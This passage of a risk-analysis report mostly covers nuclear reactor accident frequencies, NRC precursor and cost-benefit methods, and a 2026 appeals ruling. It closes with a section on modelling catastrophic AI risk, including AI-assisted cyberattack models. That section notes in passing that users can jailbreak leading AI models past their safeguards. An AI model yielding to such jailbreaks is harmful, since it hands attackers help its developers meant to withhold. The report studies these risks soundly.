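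Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), in *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*, also argued that the risk of a major accident is much greater than the industry believes, but they counted different events. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* ranks events by cost in dollars, which allows reactor accidents to be compared with accidents elsewhere in the fuel cycle and yields more than three times as many events as studies that use only the official international severity scale. *Of disasters and dragon kings* puts the rate of events costing at least $20 million at about 0.003 per reactor-year since Chernobyl, lower than before, which is some evidence of learning. It also finds that the largest accidents are worse than the pattern of smaller ones would suggest, and gives even odds of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years. For a fleet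 of 440 reactors, those odds imply a frequency of between 1 and 3 in 100,000 per reactor-year. Many PRAs give about the same frequency for core damage of any kind, most of which would cost far less than Fukushima.

| Accidents counted | Number | Reactor-years | Rate per 100,000 reactor-years | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Three Mile Island only | 1 | 5,000 | 20 | 1–95 |
| US, with two sodium-cooled reactors | 3 | 5,000 | 60 | 16–155 |
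| World, light-water reactors only | 2 | 15,000 | 13 | 2–42 |
| World, IMechE | 3 | 14,000 | 21 | 6–55 |
| World, Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,800 | 27 | 9–62 |
| World, Visualizing Energy | 10 | 19,000 | 53 | 29–89 |

*The ranges assume independent accidents and a constant rate. The reactor-years for light-water reactors are a rough figure.*

The usual reply is that these counts pool reactors that have little in common. Chernobyl used graphite to sustain the chain reaction and had no Western-style containment. Any list of ten also has to include small fuel melts in early gas-cooled or experimental reactors. Light-water reactors, which all American nuclear power plants now use, have had two core-melt accidents, Three Mile Island and Fukushima. On that count, 5 in 100,000 is within the range.

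Another reply is that the reactors have changed. World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* argues that the industry learns from accidents and applies the lessons to new designs and existing plants. That is true of many specific fixes, including the station blackout rule. But if analysts exclude every accident whose cause has since been fixed, they will eventually have none left, and the next accident will probably have a cause that nobody has fixed. Fukushima is hard to exclude on these grounds because its reactors were an American design, and similar ones still run in the United States.

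The comparison can also make the models look less accurate than they are, because real accidents have every kind of cause, while many published core damage frequencies cover only internal events. Including external events can make the total several times higher. Overall, the record gives good reason to doubt that the world's reactors have averaged 5 in 100,000, but it isn't enough to tell whether the right figure for today's American plants is 2 or 20 in 100,000.

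### The Lewis committee and the accidents that models miss

Calculated accident frequencies have been questioned since the method was first used. After the Reactor Safety Study came out in 1975, the NRC appointed a Risk Assessment Review Group, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to evaluate it. The group reported in 1978 that it could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. It criticized the data and the statistics but praised event trees and fault trees as a way to find weaknesses. In January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable.

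The committee had also asked the NRC to analyze "potentially significant sequences and precursors, as they appear" (quoted in NRC, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description*, 2024). A precursor is a real event that removed some of the barriers against a severe accident but did not lead to one. One had already occurred in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power and was not damaged. At Three Mile Island, a plant of similar design, the same kind of valve stuck open near full power and the operators made the same mistake.

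That mistake illustrates a lasting objection to PRA. Analysts can fairly easily model an operator who skips a listed step, but it is much harder to model one who does something harmful for what seems a good reason, because there are too many possible wrong actions to list. Defenders can fairly reply that the Reactor Safety Study had identified small leaks and human error as major contributors to risk, so the accident also supported the method.

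Analysts can look up a failure rate for a basic event such as "pump fails to start", but there is no comparable rate for a management that stops looking for problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking boric acid had corroded through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel, leaving a thin stainless steel liner to hold the pressure. The plant's owner had missed the signs for years and had persuaded the NRC to let it postpone an inspection.

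Common causes and external hazards also limit how low a frequency anyone can credibly claim. NRC records show that in 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards doubted anyone could demonstrate with great confidence a melt frequency much below 1 in 10,000, because sabotage, earthquakes and other causes could make several systems fail together. The committee therefore wanted a separate limit on how often a melt led to a large release.

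The smallest calculated frequencies are the most doubtful. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, published by the antinuclear campaign group WISE International, cites the physicist M. V. Ramana's criticism of two vendors' estimates: one core-damage accident in 1.6 million reactor-years for the EPR, a French design, and one in about 2 million for the AP1000. If there is a 1 percent chance that the AP1000's designers overlooked something that makes the true frequency 1 in 1,000, the expected frequency is at least 1 in 100,000, about twenty times the vendor's estimate. When a calculated frequency is low enough, the chance that the model is wrong adds more risk than all the accidents the model includes. The vendor's estimate is therefore weak evidence that the AP1000's core damage frequency is as low as 1 in 2 million. This argument does not show that the AP1000 is dangerous, and its simpler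 safety systems may well make it safer than older plants.

### Precursors

The NRC responded to the Lewis committee and to Three Mile Island by setting up the Accident Sequence Precursor program, which calculates how close real events came to core damage. The program starts from the reports that plant owners must file when certain things go wrong. Idaho National Laboratory screens 100 to 200 of these reports a year and discards about 85 percent. NRC analysts examine the rest with the agency's own risk models.

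NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* distinguishes two calculations. If an event such as a loss of grid power upset the plant, the analyst calculates the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance of core damage given that event. The analyst assigns a probability of 1 to the failures that occurred and leaves the other equipment at its usual failure rate, even if it worked during the event, because it could have failed.

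Take the invented plant with two diesel generators. Suppose it loses offsite power and one generator fails to start. Core damage now takes a failure of the other generator and a failure to restore power in time:

*0.03 × 0.20 = 0.006*

That is 6 in 1,000 if engineers have ruled out a cause that could also disable the second generator, and roughly double that if they haven't.

The other calculation covers equipment that was broken while nothing else went wrong. Suppose inspectors find that one generator had been unable to run for the past three months. During that time, the plant's core damage frequency from losses of offsite power was about 18 in 100,000 per year instead of 1.1 in 100,000. Over the three months, the extra probability of core damage is about 4 in 100,000.

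An event is normally a precursor if its result is at least 1 in 1 million, an "important" precursor at 1 in 10,000 and a "significant" one at 1 in 1,000. The threshold is higher for upsets at some plants. In March 2024 a transformer fire at Waterford in Louisiana had a conditional core damage probability of 6 in 1 million, but it was not classed as a precursor because the plant's threshold was 18 in 1 million. A loss of offsite power at South Texas 1 that July was classed as one, even though its probability was lower, at 4 in 1 million. A simple count of precursors is therefore a somewhat uneven measure of risk.

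*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 10 precursors in 2024. Six involved a diesel generator that was faulty or had faulty ventilation, although two of the six involved the same generator, which serves both reactors at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania. The total for 2015 to 2024 was 74, the lowest for any ten-year period since the program began. The NRC released the next annual report, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (NRC, 2026), in June 2026. The agency also includes significant precursors in its yearly report to Congress on abnormal occurrences, and for fiscal 2025 NRC staff listed no event at a power plant.

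Hunter found no significant upward trend in any group of precursors and took this as a sign that the industry's risk management and the NRC's oversight are working. With only about seven precursors a year, though, a trend test could easily miss a moderate increase. Diesel generator failures produced 16 precursors in the latest three years, tying the record from 1990–1992, but the ten-year trend is not statistically significant. The one significant trend, a decrease at boiling-water reactors, is weak evidence of improvement because Hunter tested nine groups, and one significant result could well arise by chance.

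Precursors give direct evidence on whether a generator fails 3 percent of the time, how often one fault disables two generators, and whether a plant's cooling pumps depend on a switchboard missing from the fault tree. A decade without core damage provides almost no evidence on these parts of the model. The NRC uses precursors to correct its models, for example by adding support systems or changing how the models treat common-cause failures and repairs by operators.

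They can't validate the total in the same way. The two important precursors of the decade, both losses of offsite power, account for about 65 percent of the risk from all 74. Each had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage, so the probabilities for all 74 add up to between 3 and 31 in 10,000. Dividing by about 960 reactor-years gives a crude core damage frequency of 0.03 to 0.3 in 100,000 per year, well below the figures from most PRAs.

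This does not mean that the PRAs are too pessimistic, because a single event with a 1 in 50 chance of core damage would have added 2 in 100,000 per year, and a decade can easily pass without one. NRC analysts put the chance of core damage in the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama at about 1 in 5. Estimates that old are uncertain, since the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) reports that the event trees for 1969 to 1981 were admittedly less than adequate, but the fire was clearly serious.

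The check is also partly circular, because the observed failures are real but the chance that the remaining barriers would also have failed comes from the risk model. If the model understates how often crews fail to restore power, it understates the risk of every precursor in which they must do so. An analyst can also score a broken part only after someone finds it, so the cavity at Davis-Besse added nothing to the NRC's count until 2002.

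### When a difference is sturdier than a total

Defenders of PRA concede much of this but reply that rules depend on the change in estimated risk, not the total. An error in both the base case and the adjusted case cancels out when the analyst subtracts one from the other. The example of the third power source shows how far this argument holds.

| What the original model had wrong (figures per 100,000 reactor-years) | Before the rule | After the rule | True reduction |
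|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.14 | 0.11 | 1.03 |
| It missed accidents that the third source cannot affect | 6.14 | 5.11 | 1.03 |
| Losses of offsite power are twice as common | 2.28 | 0.23 | 2.05 |
| It missed floods that the third source would survive | 3.14 | 0.31 | 2.83 |
| The third source shares the generators' weakness | 1.14 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

The second row illustrates the defenders' strong case. The model omits more than four-fifths of the plant's risk, but its estimate of the risk the rule removes is still right. The missing accidents could involve sabotage, a cracked vessel or an earthquake that wrecks all three power sources. As long as the new equipment makes no difference to them, they cancel when the risk with the equipment is subtracted from the risk without it.

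The reply fails in the last three rows, where the error is in something the rule acts on. If losses of grid power are twice as common, the reduction doubles. The percentage reduction stays the same, so this repair would still rank correctly against other repairs for the same problem, but the NRC's thresholds and dollar values use the absolute reduction. Leaving floods out of the model can make the rule look much less useful than it is. A shared weakness halves the benefit without changing the "before" figure, so even a perfect estimate of the plant's present risk would not reveal the error.

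The evidence therefore has to be good for each step between the requirement and the accident it is supposed to prevent. For the third power source, that means records of grid failures, tests of the generators under realistic conditions, and a search for shared causes of failure. Precursors help with all three, but they help less with a rule on training or management, because those steps involve the parts of the model that have the least data.

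The two runs also have to come from one model, which was not the case in the NRC's review of the station blackout rule.

Some decisions do depend on the total. According to NRC guidance, the Commission drew on the owners' PRAs in 1985 when it let two reactors at Indian Point, north of New York City, keep running. The 2015 finding that filters could not be a substantial improvement also depended on totals, because it rested on the plants already meeting the safety goals. The defenders' reply does not help with such decisions, where only a wide margin protects against an error in the total.

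### The 2026 appeals ruling

In July 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered how wide such a margin has to be. The case, *Beyond Nuclear v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026), concerned license renewals, which can add up to twenty years to a plant's operating life. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires the NRC to study the environmental effects before renewing a license. The NRC settles issues common to all plants once, in a generic statement. The 2024 revision of that statement found the impact of severe accidents "small" because the consequences, multiplied by the low probability of such accidents, were small.

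Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club argued that the NRC had not properly considered how aging parts and climate change would affect the chance of an accident. At oral argument, Judge Patricia Millett seemed to take the point seriously, asking how an assessment could be reasonable "if it's not looking at the risk to come" (Bloomberg Law, *Nuclear License Renewal Case Hinges on Scope of Future Risk*, 2025). But she and the other two judges ruled for the NRC on July 21, 2026.

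Much of the argument depended on the margin between the NRC's old and new estimates of accident impact. The new estimates were on average about 120 times lower than the deliberately high ones from 1996, which the NRC had already called small. Other factors it examined would multiply the risk by four or five. The groups did not dispute the margin and offered no estimate suggesting that climate change could use up much of it.

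The D.C. Circuit accepted the assumption that aging components fail at a constant rate, because the NRC's maintenance and inspection programs exist to keep the rate from rising. In a 2012 case, the same court had refused to let the agency rely on such programs to predict that spent fuel pools would not leak. The judges said that case was different because the NRC had now modeled severe accidents and used the programs only to support one input. They also accepted the NRC's reasoning on climate, which was that storms and floods generally contribute much less to risk than earthquakes and fires, and that existing rules require plants to withstand natural hazards.

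The figure of 120 compares two sets of NRC calculations, so it does not test either set against experience. The accident record since 1979 offers some support. It rules out an average core damage frequency more than about thirteen times 5 in 100,000, so an error in past frequency alone is unlikely to have eliminated the margin. The record can't rule out a further error in the calculated consequences or show how sixty-year-old plants will perform. The recent run of diesel generator failures is relevant to the assumption that failure rates stay constant, although Hunter's report does not show that aging caused them.

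The judges asked whether the NRC had explained itself reasonably, and they deferred to its technical judgment. They did not find that its accident frequencies are correct. NEPA only requires an agency to study the effects of its decisions, and courts give the agency wide latitude on how deeply to look. The judges also did not rule on adequate protection or on what counts as a substantial increase in safety under the backfit rule.

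The ruling does affect the search for improvements, because it lets the NRC excuse owners from repeating the review of possible safety measures required for license renewal. An owner may not have to reconsider a measure even if aging or climate change has made it more valuable than it looked twenty years ago. Opponents of a renewal can still ask the NRC to waive the generic finding for a particular plant if they can show special circumstances, and applicants must disclose significant new information.

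Beyond Nuclear's *Court says NRC doesn't have to factor climate extremes into licensing* (2026) called the decision a "shocking disregard" for worsening weather. The dispute over generic findings may soon matter less, because thirteen days before the ruling the NRC (2026) proposed overhauling its environmental reviews. Frazin's *Federal government proposes to lessen nuclear reactor environmental reviews* (2026) reports that the proposal would exempt the reapproval of existing reactors from review. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that without these reviews the public might never learn how bad an accident could be.

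## Baselines, expert judgement and break-even tests where risk models fall short

Test records and precursors can support the mechanical parts of a risk model, such as how often a diesel generator fails to start. They don't show what plant owners would have done without a rule, how a containment would behave under a load nobody has tested, or how often someone will attack a plant. For those questions, NRC staff make assumptions about voluntary measures, consult experts, or calculate how much a rule would have to achieve to be worth its cost. When none of these methods works, they make a qualitative argument.

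### Crediting what plant owners already do

A rule gets credit only for what it adds to the baseline. In Revision 5 of the NRC's guidelines, the baseline includes all existing requirements, owners' written commitments and any other rules the NRC is adopting at the same time. Voluntary measures are harder to handle, because an owner can drop them.

The analyst therefore makes two estimates, one that gives voluntary measures no credit, as if owners would stop them, and one that gives them full credit, as if owners would continue them. If the rule's benefits exceed its costs in both cases, or fall short in both, the analyst only reports the range. If the benefits exceed the costs in just one case, the analyst makes a best estimate of how much credit the measures deserve.

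If owners voluntarily keep portable generators that would work in half of blackouts, the third power source from the earlier examples is worth about $1.2 million per reactor, down from about $2.4 million without the generators.

| Cost of the third source, per reactor | Net benefit, no credit | Net benefit, full credit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.0 million | $1.4 million | $0.2 million | Worth its cost either way |
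| $1.8 million | $0.6 million | −$0.6 million | Needs a best estimate |
| $3.0 million | −$0.6 million | −$1.8 million | Not worth its cost either way |

At a price of $1.8 million, the rule is worth its cost only if there is less than an even chance that owners will keep the portable generators. Credit for the portable generators also affects the earlier screening, because the third source meets the cutoff with no credit but not with full credit.

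For the best estimate, the NRC lists signs that a measure will last. One is that the owner has already paid most of the cost and upkeep is cheap. Another is a written commitment, since the NRC can respond if an owner breaks it. The analyst also considers how many owners take part, how long the program has run, and whether the measure is undisputed standard practice. A measure still in preparation deserves more credit if its scope is clear and it will start soon. It also helps if the industry has made the measure mandatory for its own members through a committee of the Nuclear Energy Institute, its trade association. Portable generators would get a mixed score, because the owner has already bought the equipment but must pay for testing and drills every year.

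These signs don't account for the NRC's own influence. Owners may have adopted a measure because they expected a rule, and if the NRC gives the measure full credit and drops the rule as a result, they lose that reason to continue. The NRC limits this danger somewhat by not relying on voluntary measures to resolve questions of adequate protection.

Risk models usually describe plants as they are, with voluntary measures included, so an analyst who forgets to remove those measures will count their benefit in the "no credit" estimate. Revision 5 is inconsistent about how to use the estimates with and without credit. One passage calls for no credit in the base case, with credit only as a sensitivity test, while the next gives them equal weight.

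The choice of baseline could have mattered for the station blackout rule. With no credit for the industry's promise to fix some of the riskiest plants itself, the discounted value of the averted dose slightly exceeded the cost. With full credit, the same method gives a value of about $29 million, against a cost of $42 million. If avoided cleanup and replacement power costs are left out, an analyst following today's procedure would have had to judge how far to trust the industry to keep its promise.

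### Expert elicitation in NUREG-1150

NUREG-1150, the NRC's study of five plants, used expert judgement for questions it could not answer from data and physics. Its first draft, in 1987, relied on fairly informal judgements. Reviewers objected that the experts came from too narrow a group and that readers could not trace how the experts' opinions had been converted into numbers.

For the second draft, the analysts used a more formal procedure. They picked the uncertain questions that mattered most to the risk and assembled a panel for each group of questions. They chose panelists for their experience and publications. To get a range of views, they drew them from universities, consulting firms and industry as well as the national laboratories.

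At a first meeting, specialists trained the panelists to express their beliefs as probability distributions and warned them about common errors, such as overconfidence. The panelists then studied the evidence and did their own analyses. At a later meeting they explained their reasoning to one another, and interviewers questioned each of them separately, which made it harder for a forceful colleague to sway the rest. The analysts averaged the answers with equal weight for each panelist and sampled from the combined distribution in the risk calculation.

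Averaging expert judgements can hide disagreement. When panelists considered whether molten fuel would burn through the steel liner of a Mark I containment, some thought it nearly certain and others thought it very unlikely, so the average fell in a range that few of them believed. The elicitation did show where research would be most useful, and later studies found that the answer depended largely on whether water covered the floor.

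Equal weighting also gives an extreme opinion a lot of influence over the mean. If four experts put the frequency of an event at 1 in 100,000 per year and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000, the average is about 21 in 100,000. Similarly, in an NRC-funded study of earthquakes in the eastern United States, one expert's view of ground motion had a large effect on the mean hazard.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies expert judgement, argued for testing experts on questions whose answers the analyst already knows and giving more weight to those who do well. The NRC and the European Commission tried both equal and performance-based weights in a joint study of accident consequences in the 1990s. Performance-based weights can be checked, but doing well on test questions may not show that someone can predict how a containment fails.

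Reviewers of the later draft considered the process much better, but warned against substituting opinions for data or analysis. No weighting scheme can remove an error that all the experts share, and experts who have read the same papers and used the same computer codes are likely to share some errors.

### How much would the rule have to achieve?

When the staff cannot estimate a rule's benefit, they can work backwards from its cost with a break-even test:

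*minimum harm averted per year = yearly cost of the rule ÷ dollar value of a unit of harm*

They then ask whether the rule could plausibly avert that much. Revision 5 gives a 1992 example involving industrial gauges that measure materials by passing radiation through them. Some have an open gap between the radioactive source and the detector, and a worker who reaches or climbs into it receives a dose. The NRC's *Draft Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact* (1992) describes the proposal, which would have restricted the distribution of gauges whose gap could admit a sphere 30 centimeters across and whose radiation exceeded set levels.

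The staff had too little data to say how much exposure the rule would prevent. They calculated that it would be worth its cost if it averted 347 person-rem a year. At the $1,000 per person-rem then in use, that implies a cost of about $347,000 a year. They then estimated the dose at one gauge. A typical source gave 1.3 rem per hour at 20 inches, and they assumed that a worker spent four hours a year in the gap at half that rate:

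*0.65 rem per hour × 4 hours = 2.6 rem per year*

*347 person-rem ÷ 2.6 person-rem per gauge = about 133 gauges*

Licensees had about 3,000 such gauges, so the rule had to prevent exposures at roughly 4 percent of them. The staff considered this easily achievable and recommended adopting the rule.

The weak point is the 4 percent, which the NRC describes as a reduction in the rate of incidents but which is a share of all gauges. The two are equal only if a worker spends four hours in the gap of every gauge every year. If that happened at 5 percent of gauges, or 150 a year, the rule would have to prevent 89 percent of the exposures to break even. If it happened at 100 gauges, the rule could not break even at all. The test replaced an unknown benefit with an unknown number of incidents, which helps only if someone can roughly estimate that number.

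A break-even test is more convincing when the required effect is clearly impossible or clearly tiny. If the third power source cost $10 million per reactor, it would have to lower core damage frequency by about 4 in 100,000 per year to pay for itself. Losses of offsite power contribute only 1.14 in 100,000 per year at the example plant, so the third source could not pay for itself even if it worked perfectly.

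### Fitness for duty

The NRC's fitness-for-duty rules require plants to test workers for drugs and alcohol and to limit fatigue, for instance by setting minimum days off. To put such a rule into a risk model, an analyst would need to know how many workers are impaired, how many of them the rule would catch or deter, how much more often impaired workers make mistakes, and which of those mistakes could contribute to core damage.

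Plants collect data on only part of this. In 2025, 1,174 workers failed drug or alcohol tests, the most in five years, according to an NRC presentation cited in *Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations* (Moltzen, 2026). That number can rise because more workers use drugs or because the tests improve, and it doesn't measure any effect those workers had on the plant.

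When the NRC overhauled these rules in 2008, it classified the change as a substantial safety improvement worth its cost. The NRC's *List of Regulatory Actions That Rely Upon the Qualitative Consideration of Factors*, a staff review of past decisions, puts the cost at $445 million at a 7 percent discount rate and $694 million at 3 percent, but gives no dollar figure for the benefits. The staff argued that workers could cheat the existing tests, that some requirements were ineffective or ambiguous, and that technology had advanced. These are good reasons to think the old rules worked badly, but they don't show how much risk the new rules removed.

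As a rough break-even test, suppose an accident does about $17 billion of harm offsite, as in the earlier illustration, and 100 reactors have 20 years left to run. Ignoring inflation since 2008, the rule would have to lower core damage frequency by about 2.4 in 100,000 per reactor-year to break even. That is as much as the entire core damage frequency from internal events at many plants, so a reduction that large is hard to believe. With $107 billion of harm, the required reduction is 0.4 in 100,000. Mistakes by workers appear in many accident sequences, so a reduction of that size is possible, though nobody has demonstrated it.

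In June 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed more flexible drug and alcohol testing as part of a broader rewrite of its security and fitness-for-duty rules. The staff can count the savings from the change, but they have no figure for how much safety benefit would be lost because they never quantified the benefit of the 2008 rule.

### Security against attack

The safety goals do not cover sabotage. They apply only to accidental or routine releases, and in 1986 the Commission left sabotage out because it saw no basis for measuring the risk. An analyst can still write the risk as

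*attempted attacks per year × chance that an attack succeeds × harm if it does*

Consequence models can estimate the harm, and mock attacks at the plants provide some evidence on whether guards would stop an intruder, but there is no figure for the number of attempts. Unlike equipment failures, attackers also look for the weakest point. A stronger gate may send them to another entrance or another plant, so a model that treats attacks as random events would tend to overstate how much the gate reduces risk.

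When the NRC can't estimate how often attacks would occur, a security rule's legal classification matters a great deal, and the NRC has classified such rules in several ways. The staff's list includes these examples and the 2011 emergency preparedness rule, which raised similar problems.

| Action | How the NRC classed it | Cost, 7 percent to 3 percent discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Design-basis threat, 2007 | Adequate protection | Not listed |
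| Protection of sensitive security information, 2008 | Partly adequate protection | $16–19 million |
| Power reactor security, 2009 | Partly a substantial improvement worth its cost | $590–857 million |
| Aircraft impact, 2009 | Partly an administrative exemption | $5–6 million |
| Emergency preparedness, 2011 | Partly a substantial improvement worth its cost | $60–76 million |

*The remaining parts were not backfits.*

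The design-basis threat describes the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat. The Commission placed the rule defining this threat under adequate protection, so cost could not determine whether it was adopted. The 2009 security rule, by contrast, had to pass both backfit tests. The staff argued that it gave added assurance that the risk of a release was acceptably low, but said they lacked the information and models to quantify the risk reduction fully.

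By the same break-even test, the $590 million security rule would have to prevent about one successful attack every 300 years across 100 reactors if each attack did $17 billion of harm, or about one every 2,000 years at $107 billion. A reader who thinks that successful attacks would be at least that common without the rule, and that the rule would stop them, should support it. The test makes the disagreement more precise, but it doesn't estimate how many attacks the rule would prevent.

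Besides the exceptions written into the backfit rule, the Commission can use an administrative exemption to avoid making the two findings. It can do this because the Commission, not Congress, imposed the rule. According to the NRC's *Final Regulations and Orders Directed to Nuclear Power Reactors*, the Commission used such an exemption when it ordered spent fuel pool gauges after Fukushima, calling the order a "highly exceptional action".

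Some of these rules may not last. In December 2025 the NRC proposed an expiry date for the aircraft impact rule, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*. The June 2026 proposal would replace many detailed security requirements with performance standards aimed at what the NRC calls credible risks. Without attack frequencies, the NRC would have to use judgement to decide which risks are credible.

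### Can qualitative factors justify anything?

Since the 1970s, the NRC has let its staff weigh factors they cannot quantify. The practice became controversial in 2012, when the staff used such factors to recommend filtered vents that had failed the cost test. In March 2013, the Commission told the staff to ask for detailed guidance.

They replied in August 2014 with the NRC's *Qualitative Consideration of Factors in the Development of Regulatory Analyses* (2014). It defends the practice where there is no accepted measure, no method or no data, and points out that the White House budget office also expects agencies to discuss benefits they cannot quantify. In many cases the practice does little harm, because the calculated benefits already exceed the costs or the other factors are too minor to change the recommendation. For security rules, the staff often have costs but no calculated benefits.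 The practice is hardest to defend in cases like the filters, where the staff recommend a proposal even though its calculated costs exceed its calculated benefits.

The accompanying NRC list names 15 actions in which qualitative factors supported a decision that the numbers might not have justified. Two of the 15 are guides that relied on the analysis for another rule on the list. Qualitative factors do not always persuade the Commission, which in 2006 refused to issue one of the 15, a letter to plant owners about fire damage to electrical circuits.

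Critics can point to the list itself, which contains 38 factors, some of which overlap or repeat. One is "substantial increase to public health and safety", which is the conclusion the staff have to prove. Another is insufficient information to quantify the benefit, which explains why a number is missing but is not itself a benefit. The reasons given for the fitness-for-duty rule include public perception and workplace productivity. Those may belong in a general regulatory analysis, but according to the 2014 paper, only benefits to health, safety or security count in a backfit analysis.

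An analysis may also be used to rationalize a decision already made, which Revision 5 warns against. In an earlier memo on Part 20, the agency's radiation protection standards, the NRC's Commissioners dictated the closing paragraph of the staff's analysis, including the finding that the rule was a substantial increase in protection. The Commission was entitled to choose the words because the finding is legally its to make, but an analysis whose conclusion was prescribed is weak evidence that the conclusion is right.

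The NRC staff acknowledged that different staff members, given the same facts at another time, might weigh the factors differently and reach another recommendation. They proposed methods to make the reasoning more consistent, including break-even tests, best-case and worst-case calculations, and comparisons of cost per unit of benefit. They also conceded that the judgements would remain subjective and that a formal process "may imply objectivity". At a public meeting, a Westinghouse representative worried that a single case might lead the NRC to alter a framework that had lasted 40 years.

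Break-even tests seem the most useful of these methods because they require the staff to say how large the unquantified benefit must be to close the gap between benefit and cost. A list of a dozen factors can look impressive even if nobody has checked whether together they could be that large.

The Commission gave its direction on March 4, 2015, and the staff then drafted Appendix A of Revision 5, "Qualitative Factors Assessment Tools", but the draft never became final. Revision 4 has no specific method for weighing qualitative factors, but its guidance is that even an inexact number with large uncertainties is better than none, as long as the staff account for the uncertainties.

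## The evidence now available about catastrophic risk from frontier AI

The NRC could not estimate how often someone would attack a reactor, but it could model the damage from a successful attack and test the guards with mock attacks. For frontier AI, most of the calculation is as uncertain as the attack rate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the catastrophes people want to predict have not happened, so there are no past cases to count. Researchers have instead built risk models, surveyed experts, run experiments with volunteers and collected incident reports. Each kind of evidence covers a different part of the path from an AI model to a disaster.

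When the danger is that people misuse AI, the path has a simple form:

*expected harm per year = people who try × attempts per person per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success*

An AI model could raise any of these four factors. Most published measurements cover only what a model can do, which mainly affects the chance of success. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing failed laboratory work, the leading model scored 43.8 percent and virologists scored 22.1 percent on questions in their own fields, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). This is good evidence that a model can give expert advice, but not evidence of how many people would misuse the advice, whether they could carry it out, or how many others would die. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore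 treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not as estimates of risk.

### Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

The nearest equivalent to a reactor PRA is a set of nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, led the project. The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable institutions, and all nine models use the four factors above.

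To estimate each attack's chance of success, the team split it into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. Typical steps are getting into a network, gaining more privileges and moving to other machines. The attack succeeds only if every step does, so the model multiplies together the chances of each step succeeding, given that the previous one worked.

Small improvements in each step therefore compound. Suppose an attack has five steps and each works 60 percent of the time. The whole attack then works about 8 percent of the time. If AI raises each step to 70 percent, the attack works about 17 percent of the time. If AI also doubles the number of people who try, there are more than four times as many successful attacks.

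Success at the different steps may also be correlated, as failures of backup generators can be, because every step depends on how good the AI is. Suppose an analyst thinks the chance of success is equally likely to be 50 percent at all five steps or 90 percent at all five. The average per step is 70 percent, and multiplying that across the five steps again gives 17 percent for the attack. The correct average is 31 percent, because an AI that is good at one step is good at all of them. Murray and colleagues partly account for this correlation by tying the estimates to the AI's test scores and by drawing all the values in each simulation run from the same expert.

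The team estimated the baseline, in which attackers use little or no AI, from threat reports, past cases and expert review. To estimate the effect of AI, they chose two tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench, and asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given task. No data connect a test score to a crime rate, so the answers had to come from judgement.

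The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, which alone required about 50 estimates from each person. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different kinds of expert, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

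This substitution greatly affected the results for the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. Because the factors multiply, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was much larger, in some cases more than ten times as large. The results for the other eight scenarios may be too low for the same reason.

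The output is an expected loss in dollars per year, with a range. The best AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for amateur phishing. It lowered the loss for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. One plausible reason, found in the simulated experts' responses, is that clumsy AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. The simulated experts' ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which removed some of the rare, very costly outcomes that had raised the average. That part of the decrease comes from the method rather than from attackers' behavior. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

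The nine models compare attackers who have no AI with attackers who have unrestricted access to it, so none of them estimates losses with and without a safeguard. The team left out the chance that a safeguard would deny an attacker the AI's help, because users could still trick, or "jailbreak", even the leading AI models into answering. It also left out new defenses that targets might adopt. Including the chance that a safeguard blocks an attacker would add only one factor to the formula, but someone would have to measure that factor.

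Jackson and colleagues describe an alternative that uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event has a probability that depends on the events leading to it. The events include safeguards and defenses. The network is meant to show whether a threat has crossed a limit that would require action, such as pausing a release. The probabilities would still have to come mostly from experts, and Jackson and colleagues warn that well-calibrated ones are hard to get with so little past data.

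### Covering more hazards, with coarser answers

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, try to cover all the ways an AI system could harm society, including accidents and loss of human control. They cannot copy a reactor PRA directly because a neural network has no parts with known failure rates, such as a power plant's pumps and valves, and its behavior can change with further training or a new release.

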